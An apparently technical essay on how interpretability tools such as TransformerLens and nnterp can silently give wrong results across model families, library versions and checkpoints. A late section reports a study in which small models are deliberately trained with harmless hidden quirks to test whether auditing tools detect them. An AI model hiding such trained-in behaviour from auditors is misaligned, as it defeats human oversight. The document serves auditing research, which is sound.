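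But a tiny random model can pass tests that a trained model with the same architecture fails. AFMoE, an architecture from the company Arcee, applies an extra norm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A tiny random AFMoE model scored 100 on parity, hooks and weight processing. When the developers tested Trinity-Nano-Preview, a real AFMoE model with 6 billion parameters, it passed three of the four phases, but compatibility mode raised its loss from 2.34 to 10.87, about what a model would get by guessing at random among 50,000 tokens.

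The cause was folding, which isn't safe with AFMoE's extra norms. The commit message doesn't explain why the error didn't show up in the miniature. A likely reason is that an untrained norm usually has all its scales set to one, and folding a scale of one into a matrix changes nothing, even if it's the wrong matrix. If so, tests on a random-weight model would miss any error that depends on the values of the norm weights, unless the norm scales were also random.

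### Errors that appeared with new families

The largest errors in the pull request came from code that treated a Llama convention as universal. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which divide the entries of each query and key vector into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Attention then depends on how far apart two tokens are. Llama pairs each entry in the first half of the vector with one in the second half, whereas Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 pairs neighbouring entries, as NVIDIA independently documents in *nemo_automodel.components.models.ernie4_5.rope_utils*.

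Rotating the first pair of the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1, 0, 0) with ERNIE's pairs and (0, 0, 1, 0) with Llama's. Both results have the right length and number of entries, so the software raises no error, but a query that matches one will not match the other. The bridge's reconstruction of attention always used Llama's pairs. On ERNIE 4.5, this changed the logits by up to 13.6, enough to multiply a single token's odds by about 800,000.

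A one-token prompt would not have revealed the problem, because rotary embeddings affect only the attention weights, and when there is only one position to attend to, its weight is always one. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who write adapters, recommends starting with a single token and moving on to longer prompts. Someone who ran only the guide's quick comparison of logits, which uses one token, could see perfect agreement even with the wrong rotary convention.

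Microsoft's BitNet has extra norms inside its blocks, one just before the last matrix of attention and another just before the last matrix of the MLP. The bridge's reconstruction of attention omitted the attention norm, which put the logits off by hundreds. A one-token prompt would expose this error, because a norm acts on each position separately. The developers changed the shared attention code so that an adapter can insert a step at that point. They also excluded BitNet from the weight-processing phase, because its extra norms are incompatible with folding. BitNet counts as verified on the other three phases.

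Parity testing caught the errors on ERNIE and BitNet while the developers were adding those models, as intended, but it had missed a smaller error affecting DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7-Flash share a compressed form of attention, and their configurations include a setting that determines which entries the rotation pairs. The bridge read this setting but never applied it. The developers noticed only when they added GLM-4.7-Flash and one of its components differed from the original by about 0.005. The fix also corrected the code for DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same setting by default. DeepSeek-V3's test suite passed both before and after the fix.

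DeepSeek-V3's tests passed both with and without the fault, so they were not testing for it. The harm to DeepSeek users may have been small or nonexistent, since the commit message describes the affected DeepSeek code as the path for testing components, and GLM-4.7-Flash's miniature had exact parity on a full run. Still, someone relying on those tests could not have learned of the fault, which was discovered only through another company's model.

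### A silent error worked by hand

People found all of these errors by comparing the result with the original model. Without that comparison, even a large error can look like an ordinary readout, as a two-token example shows.

Suppose that a model's residual stream has two entries and its vocabulary two tokens, A and B. The unembedding is the identity matrix, so each entry of the normalized vector is directly the logit of one token. The last layer produces h = (4, 3), and the checkpoint stores the norm weights w = (0.1, 0.3). RMSNorm first divides h by its root mean square:

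√((4² + 3²) / 2) = √12.5 ≈ 3.536

x̂ = h / 3.536 ≈ (1.131, 0.849)

In some families, Gemma among them, the norm then scales by 1 + w. The logits are

(1.1 × 1.131, 1.3 × 0.849) ≈ (1.24, 1.10)

and the model predicts A with a probability of 0.54. Most families scale by w itself. A lens with its own norm code, written for one of those families, would compute

(0.1 × 1.131, 0.3 × 0.849) ≈ (0.11, 0.25)

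and put B first, also with a probability of 0.54. The checkpoint loads, the shapes match and the probabilities sum to one. Nothing in the readout suggests that it is wrong.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a family scales by w and stores the weights (1.1, 1.3), the correct logits are again 1.24 and 1.10. Code that adds one to the weights gives 2.38 and 1.95. A still comes first, so a test that checks only the top token will pass, even though A's probability has risen from 0.54 to 0.60. The final-layer check that *JLence* ran on Qwen and Gemma would detect either mistake.

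The TransformerLens developers ran into this problem with two of the families they added. NVIDIA's Nemotron models use a LayerNorm that adds one to its weights. The bridge's general LayerNorm code would have omitted the added one, so the adapter uses the model's own norm. On VaultGemma, a relative of Gemma 2, compatibility mode shifts the logits by 9.6 even with all weight changes turned off. The developers traced the error to how this mode handles norms with an offset, but they postponed the fix and excluded weight processing from VaultGemma's verification. The registry lists VaultGemma-1B as verified, but that verification covers only the default mode.

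### Causes of divergence by family

The table combines the causes in the debugging guide with those from the release notes and pull request 1542. The families are examples, and other models share many of these features.

| What differs | Families | Result if the code misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm scales by 1 + w | Gemma 2, VaultGemma, Nemotron | Activations have the wrong scale |
| Embeddings multiplied by a constant | Gemma 2, T5, Marian, M2M100 | Errors from the first layer onwards |
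| Cap on attention scores | Gemma 2 | Attention collapses onto one position |
| Cap on final logits | Gemma 2, NanoChat | Extreme logits are wrong |
| Base or scaling of rotary angles | Llama 3.1 | Wrong logits, although queries, keys and values match |
| Rotary pairs of neighbouring entries | ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4, DeepSeek-V3 | Logits off by up to 13.6 on ERNIE 4.5 |
| Extra norms inside the blocks | BitNet | Logits off by hundreds |
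| Norms on a block's output | OLMo 2, EXAONE 4.0, AFMoE | Folding changes the model |
| Fewer key and value heads than query heads | GLM-4, StarCoder2 | Attention drifts, or compatibility mode crashes |
| Gated MLP | Llama | Wrong output from the first MLP onwards |
| Name of the norm's small constant ε | Llama | Very small errors in every norm |
| No token to mark the start of a text | Qwen, MiniMax-M2, EXAONE 3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B generated nothing |

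The problem in the last row comes from the tokenizer, not the model's arithmetic. By default, the library puts a start token before each prompt. Qwen's tokenizer has no start token, so the library used the end-of-turn marker instead, and the model behaved as if the conversation were over. The guide warns that tokenizer behaviour varies between models even within one architecture, so an adapter cannot handle it correctly for all of them.

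Gemma 2 has all the features in the first four rows, and Qwen2.5 has none of them. Someone who wrote a tool for Qwen2.5 could test it on every size without running any of the code that Gemma 2 needs for those features.

### The case for a long list

A list limited to verified models would leave out nearly every model above 10 billion parameters, because the project lacked the hardware to test them. Researchers with larger machines can use the longer list of supported models to find ones that are likely to work, and then verify them. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* page has a public table listing each model's status, text-quality score, verification date and any problems. When a verification run skips the comparison with Hugging Face's model, the registry now marks the result as provisional.

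This is a good defence of the list, but not of the number in the README. Someone who reads that the library supports over 9,000 models will probably assume that somebody has tried them. The software also encourages this assumption. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.api module*, is_model_supported returns "True" for any model on the list, and a search includes unverified models unless the user asks for verified ones only. The project could easily give both totals, 15,585 listed and 1,109 verified.

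A verified status can also go out of date. Each record in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verification` module includes the date and the TransformerLens version, and the developers can withdraw it if they discover a fault. The record has no field for the version of Hugging Face's Transformers library, even though the bridge now runs that library's code. An update to Transformers could therefore change a model's behaviour under the bridge without changing its verified status.

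## A library update that changed what hooks return

A 2025 update to Hugging Face's Transformers library shows why a verification record should include the library's version. Dumas reports that, from version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple (a Python container that can hold several objects). The update did not change the models' weights but, according to Dumas, it caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

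### One expression, two meanings

Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of 20 tokens each through a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. The activation after any layer is then a tensor of shape [8, 20, 4096]. Before the update, the layer returned this tensor as the first item of a tuple, so a hook had to extract it with `output[0]`. The layer now returns the tensor directly, so `output[0]` still runs but selects only the first prompt's activations.

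| Code in the hook | If the layer returns a tuple | If it returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | All eight prompts, [8, 20, 4096] | The first prompt, [20, 4096] |
| `output[0][0]` | The first prompt, [20, 4096] | The first token of the first prompt, [4096] |
| `output[0].mean(dim=(0, 1))` | The average activation, [4096] | A single number |

A steering hook might contain the line `output[0][:] += alpha * v`, which changes the activation in place. PyTorch can add a vector of 4,096 entries to a tensor of either shape, so there is no error, but only one prompt in eight receives the steering vector. If steering raises the probability of a word by 0.40 on every prompt it reaches, the average increase over the batch should be 0.40, but the researcher will measure 0.40 / 8 = 0.05.

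A matched control would not reveal the mistake, because the random vector also reaches only one prompt and its average effect shrinks by the same factor. A test with a single prompt would not reveal it either, because the first prompt is then the whole batch and the result is correct. Varying the batch size would reveal it, because the measured effect changes too. A researcher who never varies the batch size might conclude that the vector is weak and increase α, which would make the vector too strong on the one prompt it does reach.

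The bug could also be mistaken for a difference between model families. According to nnterp's documentation, some architectures return tuples and others return tensors. If someone ran the old hook on both Llama and a family that still returned tuples, Llama would seem eight times harder to steer.

The problem in the last row of the table can also corrupt the steering vector. Researchers often compute a steering vector, such as the refusal direction, by subtracting one average activation from another. With the new return type, each average is a single number instead of a vector, so their difference is too. PyTorch will add that number to all 4,096 entries, again without an error.

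### Why few people saw it coming

Hugging Face (2025) released version 4.54.0 on 25 July. The release notes, *transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes, none of which concerns what layers return. The notes do describe a refactor that moved the code for returning hidden states and attention weights out of the models' forward calls and into a shared utility. The return type probably changed there, since layers had used the tuple to return such extras. The official option for requesting hidden states kept working, but hooks bypass it and depend on what layers return, which is an internal detail.

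NVIDIA publishes an example that replaces Llama's layers with its own. Its layers still returned tuples, so the example failed with an error on newer versions of Transformers. The pull request *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) made the layer return a tensor. It dates the change to 4.57 but reports a test on only one version, 4.57.3. Dumas's date is better supported because nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day.

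A reviewer asked whether the repair would break older versions, and sbhavani replied that it handled both, which seems wrong. The repair unwraps any tuple the layer receives, but the layer now always returns a bare tensor. Older Llama code takes item 0 of whatever a layer returns, so it would pass on only the first prompt, which is the original bug in reverse. The pull request also added a file that pins Transformers to version 4.57.0, which protects anyone who installs from it.

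### How nnterp handles the difference

nnterp is built on NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). NNsight wraps an existing PyTorch model. Inside a block of code called a trace, researchers can read or set the input and output of any of the model's modules, and anything they could do with ordinary hooks they can also do there. By adding one setting, they can send the same experiment to NDIF, a service that runs it on remote machines.

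NNsight runs Hugging Face's own model code, whereas the older TransformerLens keeps a separate copy that could diverge from the original. But NNsight's users also have to deal with all the inconsistencies in Hugging Face's code. GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama under `model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other.

Dumas wrote nnterp to remove these differences. It renames each architecture's modules so that every loaded model has `layers`, `self_attn`, `mlp` and so on in the same places. It also provides accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, which always return the tensor, whether or not the layer wrapped it in a tuple. Only people who use the accessors are protected, because `layers[5].output` still works and still returns whatever Hugging Face's layer returns.

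### What the four load-time tests can catch

When a user loads a model, nnterp runs four kinds of test.

The shape test would catch an activation of shape [20, 4096] where the batch dimension should come first, so it is presumably the one that caught the 4.54 change. It cannot distinguish activations of the same shape, such as a layer's input and output.

The attention test checks that each token's attention weights sum to one. This catches a hook that returns the raw scores from before the softmax. nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* describes a tiny GPT-J model that loaded with the basic renaming but failed this test. The fix was to write a function that finds the weights at a different point in the code. The test would miss weights on the wrong tokens, since those would also sum to one. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also warns that a model may transform the weights again before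 using them, in which case the hook returns something other than what the model used.

The third test changes an activation and checks that the output changes. It catches edits to a copy that the model never uses. But if any change in the logits is enough to pass, the faulty steering hook would also pass, because it changes the first prompt's logits. A stricter version would use several prompts and require the logits to change for each one.

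The last test skips layers by passing a layer's input on as if it were its output, and checks that this "preserves causality". Dumas doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means that later layers must compute from the substituted value, with no influence from the skipped layer. The test should catch a substitute in the wrong form, such as a bare tensor where the model expects a tuple. To avoid this mismatch, nnterp detects which form a model uses. The test would not catch a researcher skipping layer 9 instead of layer 10 by mistake, since both skips are valid.

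Not every user gets all four. The attention test runs only if the user turns on access to attention weights, which also switches the model to a slower implementation of attention. Some tests need a real forward pass, but nnterp's documentation tells people who plan to run a model remotely to turn off the setting that allows one during loading. Without a forward pass, nnterp can check the shape of the attention weights but not whether they sum to one or affect the output. As with TransformerLens, models too large for a researcher's own machine get the least testing.

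None of the four compares the model's logits with those of the untouched original. Dumas has a fair reason for leaving this out, because nnterp runs the original code, so most of the errors that TransformerLens' developers found by comparing logits could not occur. On the project page, Dumas promises "perfect compatibility", but the validation guide says that nnterp cannot guarantee this, because renaming may change behaviour in some edge cases. The documentation's home page says that a model that loads is "probably working correctly", even if nobody has officially tested its architecture. That claim is reasonable only for module names and shapes, which the tests cover.

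### Sixteen families, or 21, or 26 classes

The paper gives several figures for nnterp's coverage, and they count different things. Dumas claims "50+ model variants spanning 16 architecture families" in the abstract. "Variants" presumably means individual checkpoints, but the paper lists neither the variants nor the 16 families. Its validation section gives 21 families and refers to an appendix that lists 26 model classes Dumas tested and found to work.

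A class here is a piece of Hugging Face's code, such as Qwen2ForCausalLM. BLOOM and Gemma 3 each appear as two classes, which leaves 24 architectures. Three of these are mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen2, Qwen3 and GLM-4, in which each token uses only part of the network. Grouping each with its ordinary version gives 21, which may be how Dumas got that number. Grouping by developer and name, with all Qwen models as one family and Mixtral under Mistral, gives 17.

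Access to attention weights was unfinished for four of the 26 classes, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so "works" means less for them than for the other 22. The appendix also doesn't give a Transformers version for any class, which matters because the paper reports how one update changed two of the listed families.

### Parity in fast serving code

Some researchers don't use Hugging Face's Transformers library to run models, because other software is much faster. Neuronpedia's interp-engine runs by default on vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, but interp-engine can read and write activations at 34 points, which have the same names in models from GPT-2 to Gemma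 4.

Using vLLM for this speed brings back the risk that nnterp avoids, since vLLM does not use Hugging Face's implementation of the model. Neuronpedia therefore compared outputs for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. Lin writes that these comparisons found several incorrect outputs in the other engines, which Neuronpedia helped to fix. The announcement doesn't name the engines or give the size of the errors, but Neuronpedia has published the scripts, so others can repeat the comparisons. Neuronpedia plans to rerun them periodically.

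Such comparisons need a tolerance, because two correct programs can give slightly different numbers. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few significant digits that it has no value between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Fast code often changes the order of additions, so its results can differ from Hugging Face's even when it has no bug. The tolerance has to allow for these differences, but a loose one could hide a real fault as small as the 0.005 discrepancy that GLM-4.7-Flash exposed in TransformerLens.

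Matching outputs on unedited runs would not have revealed the tuple bug either. A model on Transformers 4.54 can match the original exactly on those runs even if the steering hook, when applied, would change only one prompt in eight. Catching the bug requires comparing edited runs with more than one prompt in the batch.

### A result belongs to a version

Researchers can protect a finished experiment by recording the versions they used and reinstalling those exact versions. But staying on an old version becomes difficult when they want to try another model family. Transformers 4.54.0, the release that changed Llama's layers, also added support for ERNIE 4.5 and EXAONE 4.0. Someone who upgraded to test a steering tool on ERNIE 4.5 could have broken the same tool on Llama, where it had already passed.

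The library has kept changing. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, the first major release in five years, brought 1,200 commits and a list of incompatible changes, including changes to tokenization. In Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0*, the developers warn that code that refers to the `rotary_fn` function inside attention modules will break. That change is easy to deal with because the developers announced it and the old code stops with an error, but other changes are harder for users to judge. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* explains that Transformers had been temporarily replacing the forward methods of a model's modules during a run, and rewrote the code responsible. Hooks attach to those same modules. There is no report that the rewrite broke any hooks, but tests that a tool passed before the rewrite cannot show whether its hooks still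 work.

nnterp has a sensible safeguard. When a user loads a model, nnterp checks whether its tests have covered the installed versions of NNsight and Transformers. If they haven't, it warns the user and suggests running the tests by hand, which takes one command and can use toy models to save time. The same rule should apply to any claim that a tool works on a model: a steering tool that passed on Llama under Transformers 4.53 is untested on Llama under 4.54 until someone runs it again.

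## Different models under one family name

Even with the software version fixed, "tested on Qwen" can refer to different architectures, because Qwen's developers have repeatedly changed the architecture and kept the name. The version numbers don't reliably show these changes. Qwen3.6 has the same architecture as Qwen3.5 and loads with the same classes, according to *Qwen3.5*, Hugging Face's guide to both models. Qwen3.5 reuses the text decoder from Qwen3-Next, even though the name Qwen3-Next suggests a version of Qwen3.

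*JLence*, the independent reproduction of the Jacobian lens, used two sizes of Qwen2.5. Its results are much weaker evidence about Qwen3.6-27B, where three-quarters of the layers have no attention weights.

### Qwen3 normalizes its queries and keys

In Qwen2.5, each attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones. Qwen3 normalizes both before the comparison. With W_q for a head's query matrix, x for its input and γ_q for a learned scale, the query becomes

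q = γ_q ⊙ (W_q x) / rms(W_q x)

where rms is the root mean square. The residual stream works as before, so a lens can still read it, and every layer still has an attention pattern. But some interventions on attention lose their effect. Suppose a hook doubles the output of W_q. In Qwen2.5, this doubles the head's attention scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the weight on the first rises from 0.73 to 0.88. In Qwen3, the factor of two appears above and below the fraction line and cancels. The hook fires, the output doesn't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head is unimportant.

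Weight folding, which moves a norm's learned scale into the next matrix, still works for the norm before the attention block. It can't remove γ_q, the query norm's learned scale, because no matrix follows that norm before the model compares queries with keys.

### Qwen3.5 replaces most of its attention

Only every fourth layer of Qwen3.5 has full attention. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses all earlier tokens into one matrix of fixed size. This hybrid design will probably last. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that a hybrid of this kind did better than a full-attention model of the same size on eight of nine benchmarks.

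With S_t for the matrix after token t, and q_t, k_t and v_t for the token's query, key and value, a Gated DeltaNet head computes

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The number α_t, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The number β_t, also between 0 and 1, controls how far the new value replaces whatever the matrix already held under the same key.

The head has no attention weights, but we can calculate how much each earlier value contributes to y_t. Suppose two tokens share a key k of length one, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. After the first token, the matrix holds 0.5 k v₁ᵀ. The second token multiplies this by 0.9 × 0.5 and adds 0.5 k v₂ᵀ, so a query equal to k returns 0.225 v₁ + 0.5 v₂. These coefficients add up to 0.725, and both would be negative if the query pointed the opposite way. They are not probabilities, so nnterp's test that attention weights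 sum to one would reject them even if the software had computed them correctly. Each coefficient also reflects several tokens, because a short convolution before the recurrence blends each token's key and value with those of the preceding tokens, three by default.

*TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B uses ordinary attention only in layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of 24, counting from zero. A tool that reads ordinary attention patterns therefore covers only a quarter of the layers. Hugging Face's standard description of the model's output, however, lists attention weights for each layer. If the software returned a list of only the six patterns, a researcher who asked for item 3 would get layer 15 instead of layer 3. Adapters for TransformerLens must copy the list of layer types from Hugging Face's configuration, because TransformerLens' own tools cannot otherwise access it.

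Interventions on attention have a similar gap. To test whether information travels from one token to another, researchers sometimes block attention between them. In Qwen3.5 they can do this only in the full-attention layers. The information can still pass through the other layers, so if the model's answer doesn't change, that is poor evidence that the connection was unimportant. *TokenGate* (2026), a method for dropping unneeded tokens from long prompts, ran into the same limitation on Qwen3.5-2B. It works partly by adjusting attention scores, which the Gated DeltaNet layers lack. Those layers summarize all the tokens in a matrix, and a single token can't be deleted from it. The separate query and value projections that the method fine-tunes also exist only in the full-attention layers. A script that hooked every module named as a query projection would therefore reach only 6 of the 24 layers,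 without raising an error.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the linear layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because the model has three times as many linear layers as attention layers. Still, someone who studies only the attention patterns is probably missing much of what the model does.

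A lens on the residual stream works better, because both kinds of layer add their output to the same stream, but it must apply the right final norm. The Qwen Team says Qwen3-Next uses "zero-centered" RMSNorm, which scales by 1 + w, while Qwen2.5 scales by w. Qwen3.5 reuses Qwen3-Next's decoder, so it should have the same norm. A lens with its own norm code, tested on every size of Qwen2.5, would then give wrong results on Qwen3.5 for the same reason it does on Gemma.

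Folding the norm's scale into the weights also needs new code. In Qwen2.5, three matrices take the output of the norm before attention. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, six matrices take the norm's output: those for the query, key and value, the two that set α and β, and one for an output gate. Software that folded the scale into only the first three would give the other three the wrong input.

Some versions also use a mixture of experts. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers, each with a mixture-of-experts block in place of the ordinary MLP, and uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token. For each token, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert always runs. A tool that tracks "neuron 500 in layer 10" must therefore specify the expert, and that neuron does nothing on most tokens. A steering vector can also change which experts the router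 picks, so a small increase in the vector's strength could cause a sudden change in the output. The dense Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers with ordinary MLPs, so it has neither problem.

| Tool or step | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens on the residual stream | Defined | Defined | Defined, with a norm that scales by 1 + w |
| Attention patterns | Every layer | Every layer | One layer in four |
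| Folding the norm before attention | Into three matrices | Into three, but the query and key norms remain | Into six in linear-attention layers |
| Readout of single MLP neurons | One set per layer in dense models | One set per layer, or one per expert | One set per layer, or one per expert |

### Mamba and tests built for transformers

Mamba, a separate line of models, has no attention in any layer. Its blocks carry information forward in a recurrent state and add their output to a residual stream, so researchers can still use a logit lens. TransformerLens has adapters for the first two versions of Mamba, and its developers report that the output matches Hugging Face's exactly. Researchers can hook the projections inside each block. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens also has a function that computes a matrix they can compare with a transformer's attention pattern.

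As of June 2026, the library's general verification program didn't cover these models because it relied on a transformer's hook names and block structure, and on norms that it could fold. The developers wrote 81 separate tests for Mamba instead. This was reasonable, but it meant that "verified" didn't mean the same thing for every model in the library.

The developers have since run the general program on some relatives of Mamba, including a small test checkpoint of FalconMamba, which scored 100 on output, hooks and weight processing. FalconMamba has almost the same modules as the original Mamba, but it normalizes three signals inside each block, so the Mamba name also covers more than one computation. When the developers left this step out of their own reconstruction of the block, the error rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001.

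Text generation in TransformerLens crashed on IBM's Bamba, which mixes Mamba layers with attention, because the code passed it a cache argument meant for the first Mamba. While fixing this, the developers also corrected the cache for NVIDIA's NemotronH, a hybrid that the library already supported, and its generated text now matches Hugging Face's.

### Four residual streams in one Qwen model

Every lens described so far relies on a single residual stream. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Qwen Team presented in August 2026, has four parallel branches instead. Each block reads them through a gate that sets how much of each entry to take, then writes its result back.

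A lens therefore has no single vector h_l to decode. A simpler model with two branches and two tokens, A and B, shows why. Its unembedding uses each entry directly as a logit. If the branches hold (4, 0) and (0, 3), the first gives A and the second gives B. Their sum, (4, 3), gives A. A block that adds half of the first branch to all of the second gets (2, 3), which gives B. All of these are readouts of "the residual stream at layer l", so a developer has to choose one and justify it.

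The Jacobian lens extends naturally to all four branches. Its matrix would contain the derivatives of the final vector with respect to each branch, so it would have four times as many columns, and the average would account for the gates. Fitting would need no more backward passes than before, since their number depends on the size of the final vector. The logit lens can't be extended this way, because the identity matrix can't turn four vectors into one.

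Researchers must also choose which of the four branches to steer. The Qwen Team found that letting each block read only its two highest-gated branches barely raised the loss at first, but did harm as training went on. A vector added to one branch may therefore have little influence on blocks that mostly read the others. If the software stores the branches along an extra dimension, PyTorch will add an ordinary steering vector to all four without an error, even if the researcher didn't intend that.

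Patching in the earliest layers has a different problem. At layer 2, the model looks up extra vectors for short sequences of input tokens and adds them to its activations. If a researcher replaces the layer-1 activation for "Colosseum" with one for "Eiffel Tower", the lookup still uses the original prompt's tokens, so it can reintroduce information about the Colosseum at layer 2.

### Same architecture, different checkpoint

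Comparing only models with the same architecture removes these differences, but two checkpoints with identical code can still need different treatment. The most common case is a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

*Jacobian Lens Playground*, a web page where people can chat with a model and view or edit its activations, offers only lenses fitted on the exact checkpoint in use. It hides the lenses for Gemma 4, which exist only for the base models, because using them on the instruction-tuned versions "would invalidate the fitted lens". Instruction tuning does change the derivatives used to compute the lens's matrix, but the page gives no measurement of whether this makes the lens much less accurate. The rule is still a sensible default, because the wrong lens would fit the model's dimensions and produce readable words, so users might not notice the mismatch.

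Tokenizer settings can also make a tool act on the wrong token, and they vary even within one architecture. One such setting is the chat template, which wraps the user's message in special markers. A tool that steers "at the last token" acts on the last word of the prompt in a base model, but on a marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat model. Another is the padding side. If the tokenizer pads on the right, the last position of a short prompt in a batch contains no text.

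TransformerLens' registry leaves out quantized checkpoints, but that isn't evidence for or against a particular lens or steering vector working on their rounded weights. The omission affects many users, because Qwen3.6-27B's weights take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each and a quarter of that at 4 bits. People repost the model in GGUF, a file format that usually holds quantized weights, with Qwen's original description. A reader who goes by the description could easily mistake a result on the rounded weights for one on the originals.

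Some checkpoints are defective. One LongT5 checkpoint from Google lacks the weights of its output head, the unembedding, and its configuration isn't set to reuse the input embeddings instead. Hugging Face's library therefore fills the head with new random numbers on every load. TransformerLens' developers found that the head was the only one of the checkpoint's 234 components that didn't match the original. A logit lens on this checkpoint would return random words that change each time the model is loaded. Someone who tested only this LongT5 checkpoint might report that the logit lens doesn't work on the architecture. Loading the model twice and comparing the logits would reveal the fault.

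A tiny Llama 4 checkpoint, published for software tests, contained uninitialized expert weights. Some were not valid numbers and others were around 10³⁸, so the model produced no valid output even in Hugging Face's own code. The developers replaced the faulty weights in a local copy, which then scored 100 on output, hooks and weight processing. Those scores are evidence that the adapter works, but anyone who downloads the published checkpoint will get different results. The developers also rejected a tiny Nemotron checkpoint whose tokenizer produced token IDs outside the model's vocabulary, and a tiny mBART checkpoint that was mislabelled as BART in its configuration.

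### The same tool after different training

The checkpoints above differ in ways a careful tester could spot from the files. Training can also change what a tool finds in two models that have the same architecture and behave almost identically. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have an odd behaviour to check whether their tools detect it.

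The team built 61 models from two small ones, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. It trained the quirks in using example conversations, synthetic documents about the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, DPO). It ran each method with and without unrelated data mixed in. In a seventh, "integrated" method, it repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with less than 2.5 percent of the data altered or added, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a quirk.

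A tool might find one quirk more easily just because the model shows it more often, so the team adjusted the training until the models within each group showed their quirk at similar rates. The five OLMo submarine models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 percent of answers to military prompts, compared with 21 percent for the original model.

The next table shows how well the logit lens revealed the submarine quirk when applied to the difference between each trained model's activations and a reference model's. Each score is the average probability on tokens related to the quirk, counting only the lens's top 100 tokens. OLMo2-1B has 16 layers, so layer 15 is the last.

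| Training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed data | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the model trained on conversations without mixed data scores 20 times as high as the integrated DPO model. At layer 14, it has the lowest score of the five. A developer who tested the lens on only one of these models, at only one layer, could report either a striking success or a near-total failure, and accurately name the model as OLMo2-1B in both cases.

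The reference model matters even more. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the lens directly to the activations of the most readable submarine model, without subtracting anything, its score at layer 15 fell from 0.687 to 0.000012. People auditing an ordinary model can't count on having a version that lacks the behaviour to use as a reference.

Other tools' results also depended on the training method. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent for integrated DPO. The average was 16.3 percent for fresh models that acquired their quirks by training on quirky models' answers. Steering worked best in the middle layer for finding the Italian-food quirk and in later layers for the submarine quirk, so the best layer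 depended on the quirk even within one architecture.

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in nearly every group. The team notes one exception for the logit lens, where the integrated Italian-food model scored highest. That score comes from layer 7, where the Italian-food results did not exceed the noise, so the exception may not be real. Mixing in unrelated data, which people often expect to hide a quirk, had no consistent effect on the oracles. In eight comparisons on OLMo, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and barely changed in four.

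Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences. Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders changed the scores very little, although the tools generally did poorly on that quirk, so the scores had less room to vary. The bigger limitations are that both models have only about a billion parameters and that the quirks are trivial. The judge that scored the lens tokens was also told which quirk to look for, so a real auditor would probably do worse.

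### Fitted tools on tuned models

In the same experiments, Szablewski and colleagues mixed checkpoints, which the Playground's rule forbids. They fitted a Jacobian lens on each reference model, then applied it to the tuned models with quirks, using each tuned model's own unembedding. The lens picked up several quirks about as well as the logit lens did. But the team took the best result from three layers, including the last, where the two lenses are identical by construction. They also didn't fit new lenses on the tuned models for comparison, so the results can't show how much less accurate the borrowed lenses were.

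The change between checkpoints was also small. Most of the OLMo models with quirks started from an instruction-tuned version and were then trained on between a few hundred and about 13,500 further examples. Turning a base model into a chat model takes far more training than that, so success here would be only weak evidence that a lens for the base version of Gemma 4 works on the chat version.

The team also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. They applied one from Google's Gemma Scope 2, trained for gemma-3-1b-it, to 12 Gemma models with quirks. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, the share of quirk-related features exceeded the noise threshold in only one model (0.062 against 0.057). The threshold was the 95th percentile of the estimated noise, so one pass in 12 is about what chance would produce.

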